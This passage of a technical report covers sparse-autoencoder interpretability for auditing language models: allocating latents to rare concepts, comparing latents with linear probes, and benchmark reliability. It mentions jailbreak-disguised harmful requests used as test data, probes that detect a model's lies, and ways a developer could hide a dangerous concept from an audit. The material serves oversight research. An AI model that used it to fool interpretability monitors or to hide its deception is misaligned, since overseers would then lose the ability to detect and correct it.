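The number of concepts a dimension mixes can't be observed directly, so the method uses the dimension's variance as a guide and gives more weight to dimensions that vary more. On Pythia 160M, this raised the score for how well a language model could describe the latents by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The largest gain, in one of the later layers, was 6.9 points.

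This method doesn't require a list of concepts, but it may not help rare ones. The theory behind it assumes that all concepts are equally common, but a concept that occurs once per million tokens adds almost nothing to the variance of any dimension. If such a concept lies mostly in dimensions that otherwise vary little, the new weights would make it count even less. Cui and colleagues did not report results by concept frequency, so how often this happens is unknown.

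### Setting latents aside for rare events

Researchers can also control how often each latent fires. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target firing rate. Its method, Group Bias Adaptation, adjusts each latent's bias, the constant added to its input before ReLU or a similar function determines whether it fires. Lowering the bias makes the latent fire less often.

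Every 50 training steps, the method checks how often each latent has fired. It lowers the constant if the rate is above the group's target, and raises it if the latent has fired on fewer than one token in a million. Otherwise, the constant doesn't change, so the target is an upper limit on the firing rate. In the main experiments, ten groups had targets ranging from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%.

Reserving some latents to fire rarely doesn't guarantee that they will represent rare concepts. A latent capped at firing on 0.1% of tokens can't represent all of a concept that occurs on 5% of them, but 50 such latents could each represent a fiftieth of it. A common concept that varies continuously, as the days of the week or colours do, could therefore use up the latents meant for rare ones.

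Chen and colleagues have some evidence that this need not happen. In their theory and in tests on artificial data, a concept's latent usually comes from a group whose target is close to the concept's frequency. They also prove that a version with a single group recovers every concept under certain assumptions about the data.

They then trained dictionaries of about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 100 million tokens. Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK with the same number of firing latents, and better than either a penalty on total strength or a version with only a single group. More of its strongest latents than TopK's reappeared in runs with different random starts, but the strength penalty did better than Group Bias Adaptation in three of four comparisons.

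Reserving latents in this way apparently worsens average reconstruction only slightly. But the researchers did not measure whether the language-model dictionaries had resolved more rare concepts. The lowest target firing rate is also one token in a thousand, about 12,000 times the threshold frequency of the largest Claude dictionary. A latent that correctly represented a concept at that threshold would fire so rarely that the method would treat it as inactive and push it to fire on other things.

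Feature Choice dictionaries require every latent to fire on some tokens in every batch. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from a table of how strongly each latent responds to each token in a batch, with a row for each token and a column for each latent. TopK keeps the largest entries in each row, whereas Feature Choice keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each column.

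Equal quotas work badly. In the experiments, latents fired on an average of 0.8% of tokens. With equal quotas at that rate, a concept present on 10% of tokens would need about a dozen latents just to cover every occurrence. Ayonrinde therefore also tried quotas that follow Zipf's law, with the latent of rank *i* getting a number of tokens proportional to

1/(*i* + β)^α

Here α and β are constants that set how quickly the quotas fall, and they are unrelated to the exponents in the allocation model. Existing dictionaries for GPT-2 small fit this curve well with α close to 1 and β close to 7. These quotas recovered over 10% more of the model's performance than equal quotas did. They keep common latents common, so they mainly protect latents at the bottom of the list and move little capacity to rare concepts.

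Ayonrinde also found that the rarest latents in existing dictionaries fired less often than the curve predicts. A latent that rarely fires gets little training, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less and may eventually stop firing altogether. An additional loss trains these "dying" latents on the remaining error before that happens.

Feature Choice had no dead latents, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents. The quotas guarantee this, so it doesn't show that every latent has a meaning. The main experiments used GPT-2 small and batches of 1,536 tokens, so a latent that must fire at least once per batch fires at least 650 times per million tokens. If its concept occurs once per million tokens, nearly all of those firings are false positives. Such a latent could meet its quota on its concept alone only if batches had about a million tokens.

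### How many latents should fire at once?

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that letting more latents fire on each token can leave less room for rare concepts. The experiments used TopK dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, with 32, 64 or 128 firing per token, and paraphrases to test how reliably latents for rare features respond.

Going from 32 to 128 firing latents lowered this reliability by 14.8 percentage points on average, even though reconstruction improved. Changing the width moved it by only about 2 points. With 128 firing, 54% of cases were close to the cut-off between firing and not firing, compared with 10% with 32 firing. Near the cut-off, a small change in wording can switch a latent off.

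These dictionaries were small, but the result conflicts with Peng and colleagues' remedy for splitting, which was to let more latents fire. Letting more latents fire may therefore help an auditor detect broad concepts but make latents for rare ones less reliable.

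## How can an auditor check whether a concept has been resolved?

Many attempts to give rare concepts their own latents have improved average reconstruction, but few researchers have checked whether a particular concept gained one. An auditor can check this with labelled examples by finding the latent that best detects the concept, measuring its errors on new text, and comparing it with a linear probe trained on the same activations. If the probe detects the concept but no latent does, the information is in the model but the dictionary has not resolved the concept.

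### Choosing the examples

The auditor needs positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which don't. Some of the negatives should be near misses, because otherwise a latent for a broader concept will pass. A latent for weapons can separate requests for bomb-making instructions from requests for recipes, but it would also fire on a news report about a bombing.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a demanding test for harmful intent in users' requests. They created near misses by adding instructions that made harmful requests harmless, such as asking the model only to count the words. They also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal.

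The positive and negative examples should not differ in irrelevant ways. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their first examples well, because only the harmless ones included questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that told AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.) The latent fired mostly on punctuation, and the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop.

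### Testing the best latent

The auditor uses half of the examples to find the latent that best separates positives from negatives, then tests that latent on the other half. The test needs unused examples because some latent in a large dictionary may separate the first half by chance. For example, a latent that fires at random on half of all texts has about a one in a million chance of firing on all of ten positive examples and none of ten negative ones. A dictionary of a million such latents would contain about one that does so.

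The problem occurs in practice, even though real latents don't fire at random. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that even untrained dictionaries matched labelled concepts better as their width grew from 128 to 4,096. The researchers therefore subtract an untrained dictionary's score from the trained dictionary's score.

The auditor measures the latent's recall and precision on the unused examples. Recall is the share of positive examples on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of its firings that are on the concept. Absorption can leave a latent with high precision but low recall, because narrower latents fire in its place.

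The auditor should also include some new text of a different kind, such as text in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

### Adding the probe

The auditor then trains a linear probe to detect the same concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend giving both methods matched information so that the comparison is fair. Here, that means the same layer, tokens and labels. If the probe and the latent both do well on the new text, the dictionary has resolved the concept. If only the probe does well, the concept may be spread over several latents, or the dictionary may have lost the information.

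The auditor can tell these two cases apart by training a second probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. If it does as well as the first probe, the dictionary has kept the information but spread it over several latents. If it does worse, some of the information is missing from the reconstruction.

If both the first probe and the latent do badly, the auditor can't conclude much, because the model may not represent the concept, or the probe may have had too few examples or learned the wrong thing from them.

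### How many examples are enough?

Suppose the latent fires on all *n* positive examples. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *m* ≈ 3/*n*, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. One miss raises this limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

| Positive examples, none missed | Miss rate is below | Ordinary text needed if the concept occurs once per million tokens |
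|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 million tokens |
| 60 | 4.9% | 60 million tokens |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300 million tokens |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 billion tokens |

Collecting positive examples from the texts on which the latent fires would leave out every miss, so the auditor needs another way to find them. For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, finding 300 examples in ordinary text would mean searching about 300 billion tokens. In practice, somebody will have to write most of the examples or have a language model write them. The limit then applies only to text like those examples, and ten paraphrases of one passage provide less evidence than ten separate passages.

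Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model in this way, but started from latents instead of concepts. They gave the model texts on which a latent had fired, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, from a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures were rarely due to flaws in the new texts. Human raters called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

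Such misses may be more common for rare concepts, but this study can't show it, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents for which they found fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. That rule and a second check on shortened texts removed 79% of the latents. Average recall fell as dictionaries grew wider.

Measuring false alarms takes a much larger sample. Suppose a concept occurs once per million tokens, and its latent fires every time it occurs but also on one in 10,000 other tokens. There will be about 100 false alarms for each real case, so precision is about 1%. A test with 300 positive and 300 negative tokens would probably contain no false alarms, so the measured precision would be 100%. To show that false alarms are no more common than the concept, the auditor would need about 3 million negative tokens without a false alarm. The auditor can reduce the work by running the dictionary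 on ordinary text and reading only the passages where the latent fires.

### Why reconstruction scores do not show the gap

Suppose a dictionary explains 80% of the variation in the activations but completely misses a concept that occurs once per million tokens. If those tokens vary about as much as others, they contain a millionth of the total variation. Even if the concept accounted for all the variation on its tokens, adding a perfect latent for it would raise the fraction of variation explained only from 0.800000 to 0.800001. If the concept accounted for 5% of the variation on its tokens, the fraction would rise by 0.00000005, and the reconstruction error would fall by 0.000025%.

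Sampling noise alone would hide the missing concept's effect on the average unexplained share. If that share has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens, its average over a million test tokens has a standard error of 0.0001, which is a hundred times the largest change the missing concept could make.

Reconstruction can also be a poor guide for more common concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024. Newer types tended to give slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction loss had improved more clearly, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that it may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

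### What happened when researchers compared latents with probes

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those latents. They compared this classifier with five kinds trained directly on the model's activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

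They then tested whether adding the dictionary method helps someone who already has the five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the dictionary method in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. It also didn't improve the average score when they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled some examples.

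The rarer class still made up at least 5% of the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that occur once per million tokens. It also tested groups of latents rather than single ones.

The dictionary method's win rate depended on whether both sides had the same information. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text raised the rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

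Smith and colleagues tested both single latents and groups of latents. They used 4,046 training examples from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not separate even the training examples. Groups of about 20 latents nearly matched the probe on familiar requests but did clearly worse on the new ones.

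They also trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction. On familiar requests, these probes did almost as well as probes trained on the activations, but on the new requests their AUROC was 0.048 lower. There, the reconstruction probes ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about one in 20 pairs, compared with one in a thousand for the activation probes. So the dictionary had lost some of the information and spread much of the rest over several latents.

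Training data explains part of the gap. The original dictionary, like the one that lacked a latent for harmful requests in Qwen, was trained on web text presented as users' prompts. Further training on real conversations closed about half the gap between the best latent and the probe. But adding the harmful requests from the probe's training data made no significant difference, which suggests that rarity was not the only cause. Because of these and similar results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

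Newer results are similar. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested dictionaries designed to learn the same latents from different random starts. On the 113 tasks, they performed about as well as the best SAEs, whether the classifier used one latent or five. The gap also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a model that analyzes particle-detector data. A linear probe could predict large errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for this.

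### Is a probe a fair standard?

A probe can outperform the best latent even when the dictionary hasn't missed a concept the model uses. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model. The probe could be combining many concepts, and even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for harmful intent. The model's boundary between harmful and harmless may also differ slightly from the labellers', so a latent that matched the model's boundary exactly would score below a probe trained on the labels. An auditor could check for this mismatch by testing how well the latent and the probe each predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses.

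Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the labels were mistaken in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On the mislabeled sentences, a single latent was right considerably more often than the ordinary probe, which had learned from the mistaken labels.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to comparing dictionaries with probes on known concepts, because they think dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. They find it unsurprising that probes win this comparison, since a dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the activations. In one of their examples of discovery, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A latent for that word was active before the model began the line, so the model had planned the rhyme.

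They add that low recall does less harm in discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label data for it directly and stop relying on the latent. This is a good defence of a latent that fires on only some cases, but it doesn't help if the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

Testing known concepts still helps with discovery because it gives a rough estimate of how many unknown ones the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues similarly counted how many London boroughs had a latent. An auditor could list 60 safety-relevant concepts before looking at the dictionary and test each one. If all 60 had a latent, the 3/*n* rule would suggest that the dictionary lacks fewer than 5% of concepts like those on the list. Concepts that nobody thought to list are probably rarer, so the dictionary likely lacks a larger share of them.

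### When the probe fails

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model lacks the information because a probe performs poorly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes to detect lies told by a language model and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column shows probes trained on the same kind of lie as the test.

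| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending, for example, to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probes in the last column differed in both their training data and their activations, which were taken after the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive. Still, the contrast shows that a probe's score can badly understate what the activations contain. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, probes trained on a dictionary's latents performed about as well as those trained on the activations.

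*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that under superposition, a linear probe can work on the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on new combinations, even if each concept appeared in training. An auditor should therefore train the probe on varied examples and include new combinations in the test.

### How far can benchmarks be trusted?

Running this test for many concepts takes a lot of work, so an auditor may prefer published benchmark scores. In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection. Part of the study tested 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench, where the right answers are known.

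Probing with a few latents was the most trustworthy method. Dictionaries whose latents matched the true concepts more closely usually scored higher when a classifier used one latent to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts (a rank correlation of 0.70). The correlation was 0.01 for rarer concepts, as it should be, because the dictionaries had no room for them.

Allowing more latents made the test too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every dictionary detected the frequent concepts with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A near-perfect score with 16 latents is therefore weak evidence that any one latent represents the concept.

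Two other benchmarks failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, measures how well switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier, much as in the experiment with professors and nurses. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on both benchmarks could also fall during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary was better.

Small differences in score can also be noise. When the researcher tested one real dictionary five times, the results suggested ignoring differences below 0.4 percentage points for a single latent on the 113 tasks. For an older version with only five datasets, the threshold was 3.5 points. BeFOND's lead of 1.5 points over Matryoshka dictionaries, also on 113 tasks, would exceed the first threshold but not the second. Even a reliable average is weak evidence about rare concepts, because the 113 tasks mostly concern fairly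 common ones.

A good match on labelled data may not be enough to show that a dictionary has resolved a concept. In the June 2026 study of concept annotations, researchers trained dictionaries on two image models and matched latents to labels for birds and everyday objects. They then edited images to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. On the bird images, wider TopK dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but their latents responded much less reliably to the edits. One latent that matched "sports ball" seemed to represent tennis in general. An auditor can run a similar check on text by writing pairs of passages that differ only in the concept.

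Small groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did, but all the dictionaries still scored well below linear probes. The dictionary that failed on purple underparts had only 256 latents, and it failed even though the researchers let up to three latents stand for the attribute. They report only average probe scores, so it is unknown whether the image model itself represented purple underparts, or whether a wider dictionary would have found them.

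## Which allocation criterion should an auditor prefer?

An auditor who knows which danger to look for usually needs a probe more than a dictionary latent. For dangers nobody has listed, the best available tool is a wide dictionary that minimises average loss on varied text, with a published threshold frequency. This is the report's own argument rather than an established result, since no published study seems to have compared the criteria directly.

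An auditor can choose among five main criteria: lowest average loss, a minimum guarantee for listed concepts, risk weights, protection for the worst-served concept, and a separate dictionary for the subject of the audit. They differ in how much the auditor must know beforehand, how much a mistake matters, what other concepts lose, and how easily a developer could hide something.

The table shows how the first four criteria would divide 100 latents among concepts A, B, C and D from the earlier example, which occur 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 1 times per million tokens. As before, a concept with *n* latents has a loss of 1/(*n* + 1).

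| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Loss per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 72 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 196 |
| One latent guaranteed for D | 71 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 197 |
| Risk weight of 100 on D | 67 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 207 |
| Protecting the worst-served concept | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 427 |

A separate dictionary would leave the general one as it is in the first row.

### Lowest average loss

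Ordinary training needs no list of concepts or estimate of harm, so it avoids errors in both. But it measures importance by frequency, and very rare events can do great harm. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens comes up a thousand times over a trillion tokens of use.

The training text determines how often each concept occurs, so a developer could hide a concept by leaving out the text that contains it. The same thing can happen by accident, as it apparently did with a Qwen dictionary trained on web text, which had no latent for harmful requests.

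Average loss can also be misleading for a reason unrelated to rarity. In some models, a few extremely large values dominate the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a dictionary can reconstruct this dominant component accurately and still make large errors on everything else. Letting the component bypass the dictionary improved the reconstruction of the rest in the affected models. An auditor who relies on average loss should therefore ask for the loss calculated without the dominant component.

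### A minimum guarantee for listed concepts

With 100 latents, guaranteeing one for D raises the total loss by about 1.4 per million tokens, or 0.7%. The increase depends heavily on the dictionary's width. With only ten latents, it is 138 per million tokens, or 9%. With 198, the guarantee doesn't raise the loss, because D gets a latent anyway.

Reserving latents for a short list of concepts would displace very little from a large dictionary. Suppose a dictionary with 12 million alive latents reserves 10,000 for listed concepts. In the worst case, the reserved latents come from concepts that each have only one latent and occur about once in 12 million tokens. About one token in 1,200 would then contain a concept that had lost its latent. If the reserved latents come from common concepts that have many, every concept keeps at least one.

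Guaranteeing one group a larger minimum leaves less for the others, which can push another group below its own minimum. *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (Wójciak, 2023) proves what the best allocation is when groups in a survey have minimum sample sizes. Any group that would fall below its minimum gets exactly the minimum, and the ordinary rule divides the remaining sample among the other groups. Finding the groups that would fall below their minimums can take several rounds.

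Suppose B must have at least 20 of 100 latents, and C and D at least 10 each. If the loss curve is 1/*n*, the ordinary rule gives B about 22, C about 7 and D less than one. Raising C and D to 10 leaves 80 latents for A and B, and the rule gives B only about 19 of them. B must therefore be raised to 20, which leaves 60 for A.

Wójciak's solution exists only if the total is at least the sum of the minimums. If the two are equal, every group gets exactly its minimum. In a dictionary of four latents, giving each of the four concepts one latent would produce a loss of about 5,551 per million tokens, compared with 3,101 for the best allocation.

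Dictionaries for real models are too small to give every concept even one latent. Olah's rough argument implied more than a billion concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, while the largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents. A guarantee of one latent per concept could therefore cover at most about 1.2% of the concepts. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, a dictionary that covered the 12 million most common of a billion concepts would account for about 79% of all concept occurrences in ordinary text, even though it lacked nearly all of the concepts.

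Someone therefore has to choose the list, and a developer who chooses it can leave out a danger or define it so narrowly that the effect is the same. For example, a latent that fires on stories about deception could satisfy an entry for "deception" without ever firing when the model itself deceives.

The guarantee also needs a training method that ties a latent to its concept. *Concept-SAE* (2025) does this for image models by training some units to match predefined concepts and leaving the others free. Labels show whether and where each concept appears in an image, and training proceeds in stages to keep the free units from encoding the predefined concepts.

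Reserving a latent does not ensure that it will fire when needed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found that in TopK dictionaries, failures to fire on reworded text were concentrated among rare latents. The paper recommends reporting reliability alongside reconstruction and the number of latents. A useful guarantee would therefore specify a minimum recall on new text.

### Risk weights

A guarantee treats every listed concept alike, whereas risk weights can express that some dangers are worse than others. If *w*ᵢ is the weight on concept *i*, training minimises

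Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ)

instead of the sum without weights that Michaud and colleagues use. A weight of 100 makes D count as much as C. D's first latent then ties with C's first and B's fourth, so it comes between the 17th and the 19th instead of 198th. In the largest Claude dictionary, a once-in-a-billion concept would need a weight of about 83 to reach the threshold frequency.

Estimates of harm can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The next table shows how different weights on D would affect a dictionary of 100 latents.

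| Risk weight on D | Latents for D | Loss on ordinary text, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 196 |
| 10 | 1 | 197 |
| 100 | 6 | 207 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 236 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 329 |

Any weight between about 4 and 11 gives D exactly one latent, so a small error in the weight may not matter. A large overestimate moves many latents from other concepts to D. This reconstructs D more finely, but an auditor may need only one latent that fires on it, and a guarantee can be limited to one. If D were an all-or-nothing concept, a second latent would not reduce its loss, so an excessive weight would do no further damage.

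A developer can also easily take latents away from the dangerous concept without changing its weight, so someone who checked only that weight would miss the manipulation. Suppose D has a weight of 4, just enough for one latent. If the developer gives B a weight of 10, the best allocation becomes 48, 48, 4 and 0, and D loses its latent.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers must find the tokens where a concept occurs before they can increase the loss on them. If they have a classifier that finds those tokens reliably, they already have a detector for the concept.

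### Protecting the worst-served concept

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their position in society would choose principles that favoured the worst-off. An auditor who does not know which concept will prove dangerous is in a similar position. Under the corresponding rule, minimax, the auditor would choose the allocation that makes the largest *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) as small as possible.

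Since A, B, C and D have the same loss curve, minimax gives each 25 latents. This represents D much better but more than doubles the total loss. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated another kind of audit in which equal shares also increased the overall error. They grouped a language model's answers by how confident the model was and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 human-checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, compared with 2.46 when they checked in proportion to group size.

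Minimax helps rare concepts only if it compares the loss per occurrence. If it compared each concept's contribution to the average, *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), A would usually be the worst-served concept. The allocation would then be 91, 9, 0 and 0, which is even worse for rare concepts than ordinary training.

Comparing losses per occurrence creates another problem, because some concepts are much harder to reconstruct than others. A concept with the loss curve 1/(*n* + 1) needs one latent to halve its loss, while a concept with the curve (*n* + 1)^−0.05, which falls about as slowly as the one for high-dimensional spheres, needs more than a million. Minimax would give the second concept those latents even if it were harmless.

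When there are more all-or-nothing concepts than latents, minimax doesn't help an auditor choose between allocations. At least one concept gets no latent and has a loss of 1, so every allocation has the same worst case. This is probably the normal situation for a dictionary.

Machine-learning researchers use a related method, distributionally robust optimization, to train models that work well for every group in their data. It minimises the loss on the worst mixture of data within some distance of the training mixture. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to groups defined in advance. With strong measures against overfitting, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. An auditor could apply it to a list of concepts in the same way.

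*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) explains that the groups do not have to be known. If the smallest group makes up a fraction α of the data, training can minimise the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. That average is never lower than the worst group's loss, so reducing it limits how badly any group can do. But for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, α is one billionth. In a training run of 40 billion tokens, that fraction is 40 tokens, and 40 garbled tokens could fill those places instead of the concept's.

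Zhai and colleagues show how damaging such outliers can be. They trained small networks on 5,049 records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Training on the worst cases gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group. When they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary network fitted worst, training on the worst cases became accurate and stable. It got worse again when they gave 20% of the remaining records the wrong label.

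Their remedy comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad. Training ignores a small fraction of examples with the highest losses and concentrates on the highest-loss examples that remain. This could discard the evidence an auditor needs. If training ignores the worst 1% of tokens, it could ignore every occurrence of a missed concept that appears once per million tokens.

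*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other remedies, including the median of means, which averages each block of data separately and takes the median of those averages. A concept that occurs in only a few blocks would have almost no effect on the result. Without labels, these methods cannot distinguish a rare dangerous concept from noise. A developer could exploit this by adding enough garbled text to receive the extra weight.

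### A separate dictionary for the audited domain

Suppose an auditor has a collection of text in which D is as common as A, while B and C are as common as before. A second dictionary trained on that collection would assign four or five of its ten latents to D, whereas the general dictionary would need 198 latents to assign it one. The auditor can keep using the general dictionary, so no concept loses latents.

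The auditor has to know the domain but not the individual concepts within it. However, the domain's common concepts still get capacity first, as in the medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues.

This approach requires choosing text instead of weights, and a mistake can do just as much harm. Muhamed and colleagues warn that if the seed examples are unrepresentative, the dictionary may miss relevant concepts or inherit the examples' biases. A developer who supplied only textbook passages about computer attacks could produce a very detailed dictionary that missed what the model represents while carrying out an attack. Auditors can reduce this risk by collecting their own text, if they have enough access to run the model on it.

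### Does a known danger need a latent at all?

Reserving latents for listed dangers may be unnecessary, because a probe can detect a known concept without using any latents. Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries as tools for discovery, but even they cite a test with 500 known concepts in which the dictionary did worse than both a simple probe and a language model asked whether each text contained the concept.

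Probes are also small. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 10,000 linear probes would contain about 23 million numbers, compared with 4.6 trillion for a dictionary of a billion latents. Adding a probe does not weaken the others, so most of the work in building a long list is collecting examples.

That work can be substantial. Templeton and colleagues point out that each concept may need its own set of examples to make a probe, while a dictionary provides millions of latents after a single training run. In a few case studies, they made probes from the same small sets of examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of these probes from the text that activated them most strongly, and most of the probes did not change the model's behaviour as expected. They caution that the test used very few examples, so it doesn't show that probes are worse in general.

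A probe also depends on the auditor's idea of the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello, which represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers had first assumed that it represented whether the piece was black or white. Training a dictionary would not have required that assumption. Similarly, an auditor might look for "lying" in a model that represents lies told to please the user separately from lies told to avoid correction.

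These are good reasons to keep a dictionary, but weaker reasons to reserve latents in it. An auditor with too few examples for a reliable probe would also have trouble training a latent to match the concept. If the auditor has misunderstood the concept, a latent reserved for it would reflect the same mistake. A guaranteed latent is most useful when the auditor wants to see how a known danger combines with other concepts in the model's activity.

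### Dangers nobody has listed

An auditor cannot list a danger nobody has thought of, give it a weight or train a probe for it. Researchers have used dictionaries to find surprising things without specifying in advance what to look for. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used a dictionary to find which features of a chatbot's answers human raters preferred. In the data, which developers use to train models, the raters often favoured toxic answers.

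If nobody can say which unlisted concepts are dangerous, it makes sense to cover as many as possible, starting with the common ones, which affect more of the model's output and are easier to learn. Ordinary training does this unless common concepts can use many latents, as A does. An auditor should therefore check how many distinct concepts a dictionary covers as well as how low its loss is.

Widening the dictionary helps without requiring anyone to guess what to look for, but it is unlikely to reveal most rare dangers on its own. If the Claude rule holds, going from 12 million to 24 million alive latents would halve the threshold frequency. With a billion concepts that follow Zipf's law, the share of concepts with a latent would rise from 1.2% to 2.4%, and the share of occurrences covered would rise from 79% to 82%. Training would take about four times as much computation if the training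 data also doubled.

Varied training data can help more with concepts that are rare on the web but common in particular situations. An auditor only has to name the situations, such as long conversations, tasks with software tools, or transcripts in which the model failed a safety test. The auditor still needs some idea of where a danger might appear, but can check a list of data sources for gaps without having to list every concept the dictionary has missed, which would be impossible.

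An auditor could also reserve latents for a kind of concept without naming specific concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) do this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when comparing two language models. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. It tends to favour concepts the models share, because a single latent can then reduce the error in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore set aside some latents for each model and prevent those latents from helping to reconstruct the other model.

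They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The reserved latents recovered more of these 102 concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. But they also produced more false alarms. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, reserving 5% of the latents did not noticeably worsen reconstruction; both methods explained 81.7% of the variation.

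In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, the method found an unexpected latent that controls copyright refusals. When the researchers made it fire strongly, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The method is better for finding leads than for ruling dangers out. With 1% or 3% of the latents reserved, it missed some of the narrower political concepts that it found in Qwen with 5%, and even at 5% those concepts did not appear in every training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the supposedly exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) similarly criticises the method because many of the reserved latents represent concepts both models share. The reserved latents would also not help an auditor find a danger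 that both models represent in the same way.

### What a published threshold frequency would add

A published threshold frequency would show how rare a concept can be before an auditor should expect the dictionary to miss it, though it would not reveal unlisted dangers. The largest Claude dictionary's threshold is about one in 12 million tokens, so finding nothing alarming in it would be very weak evidence about a concept that occurs once per billion tokens.

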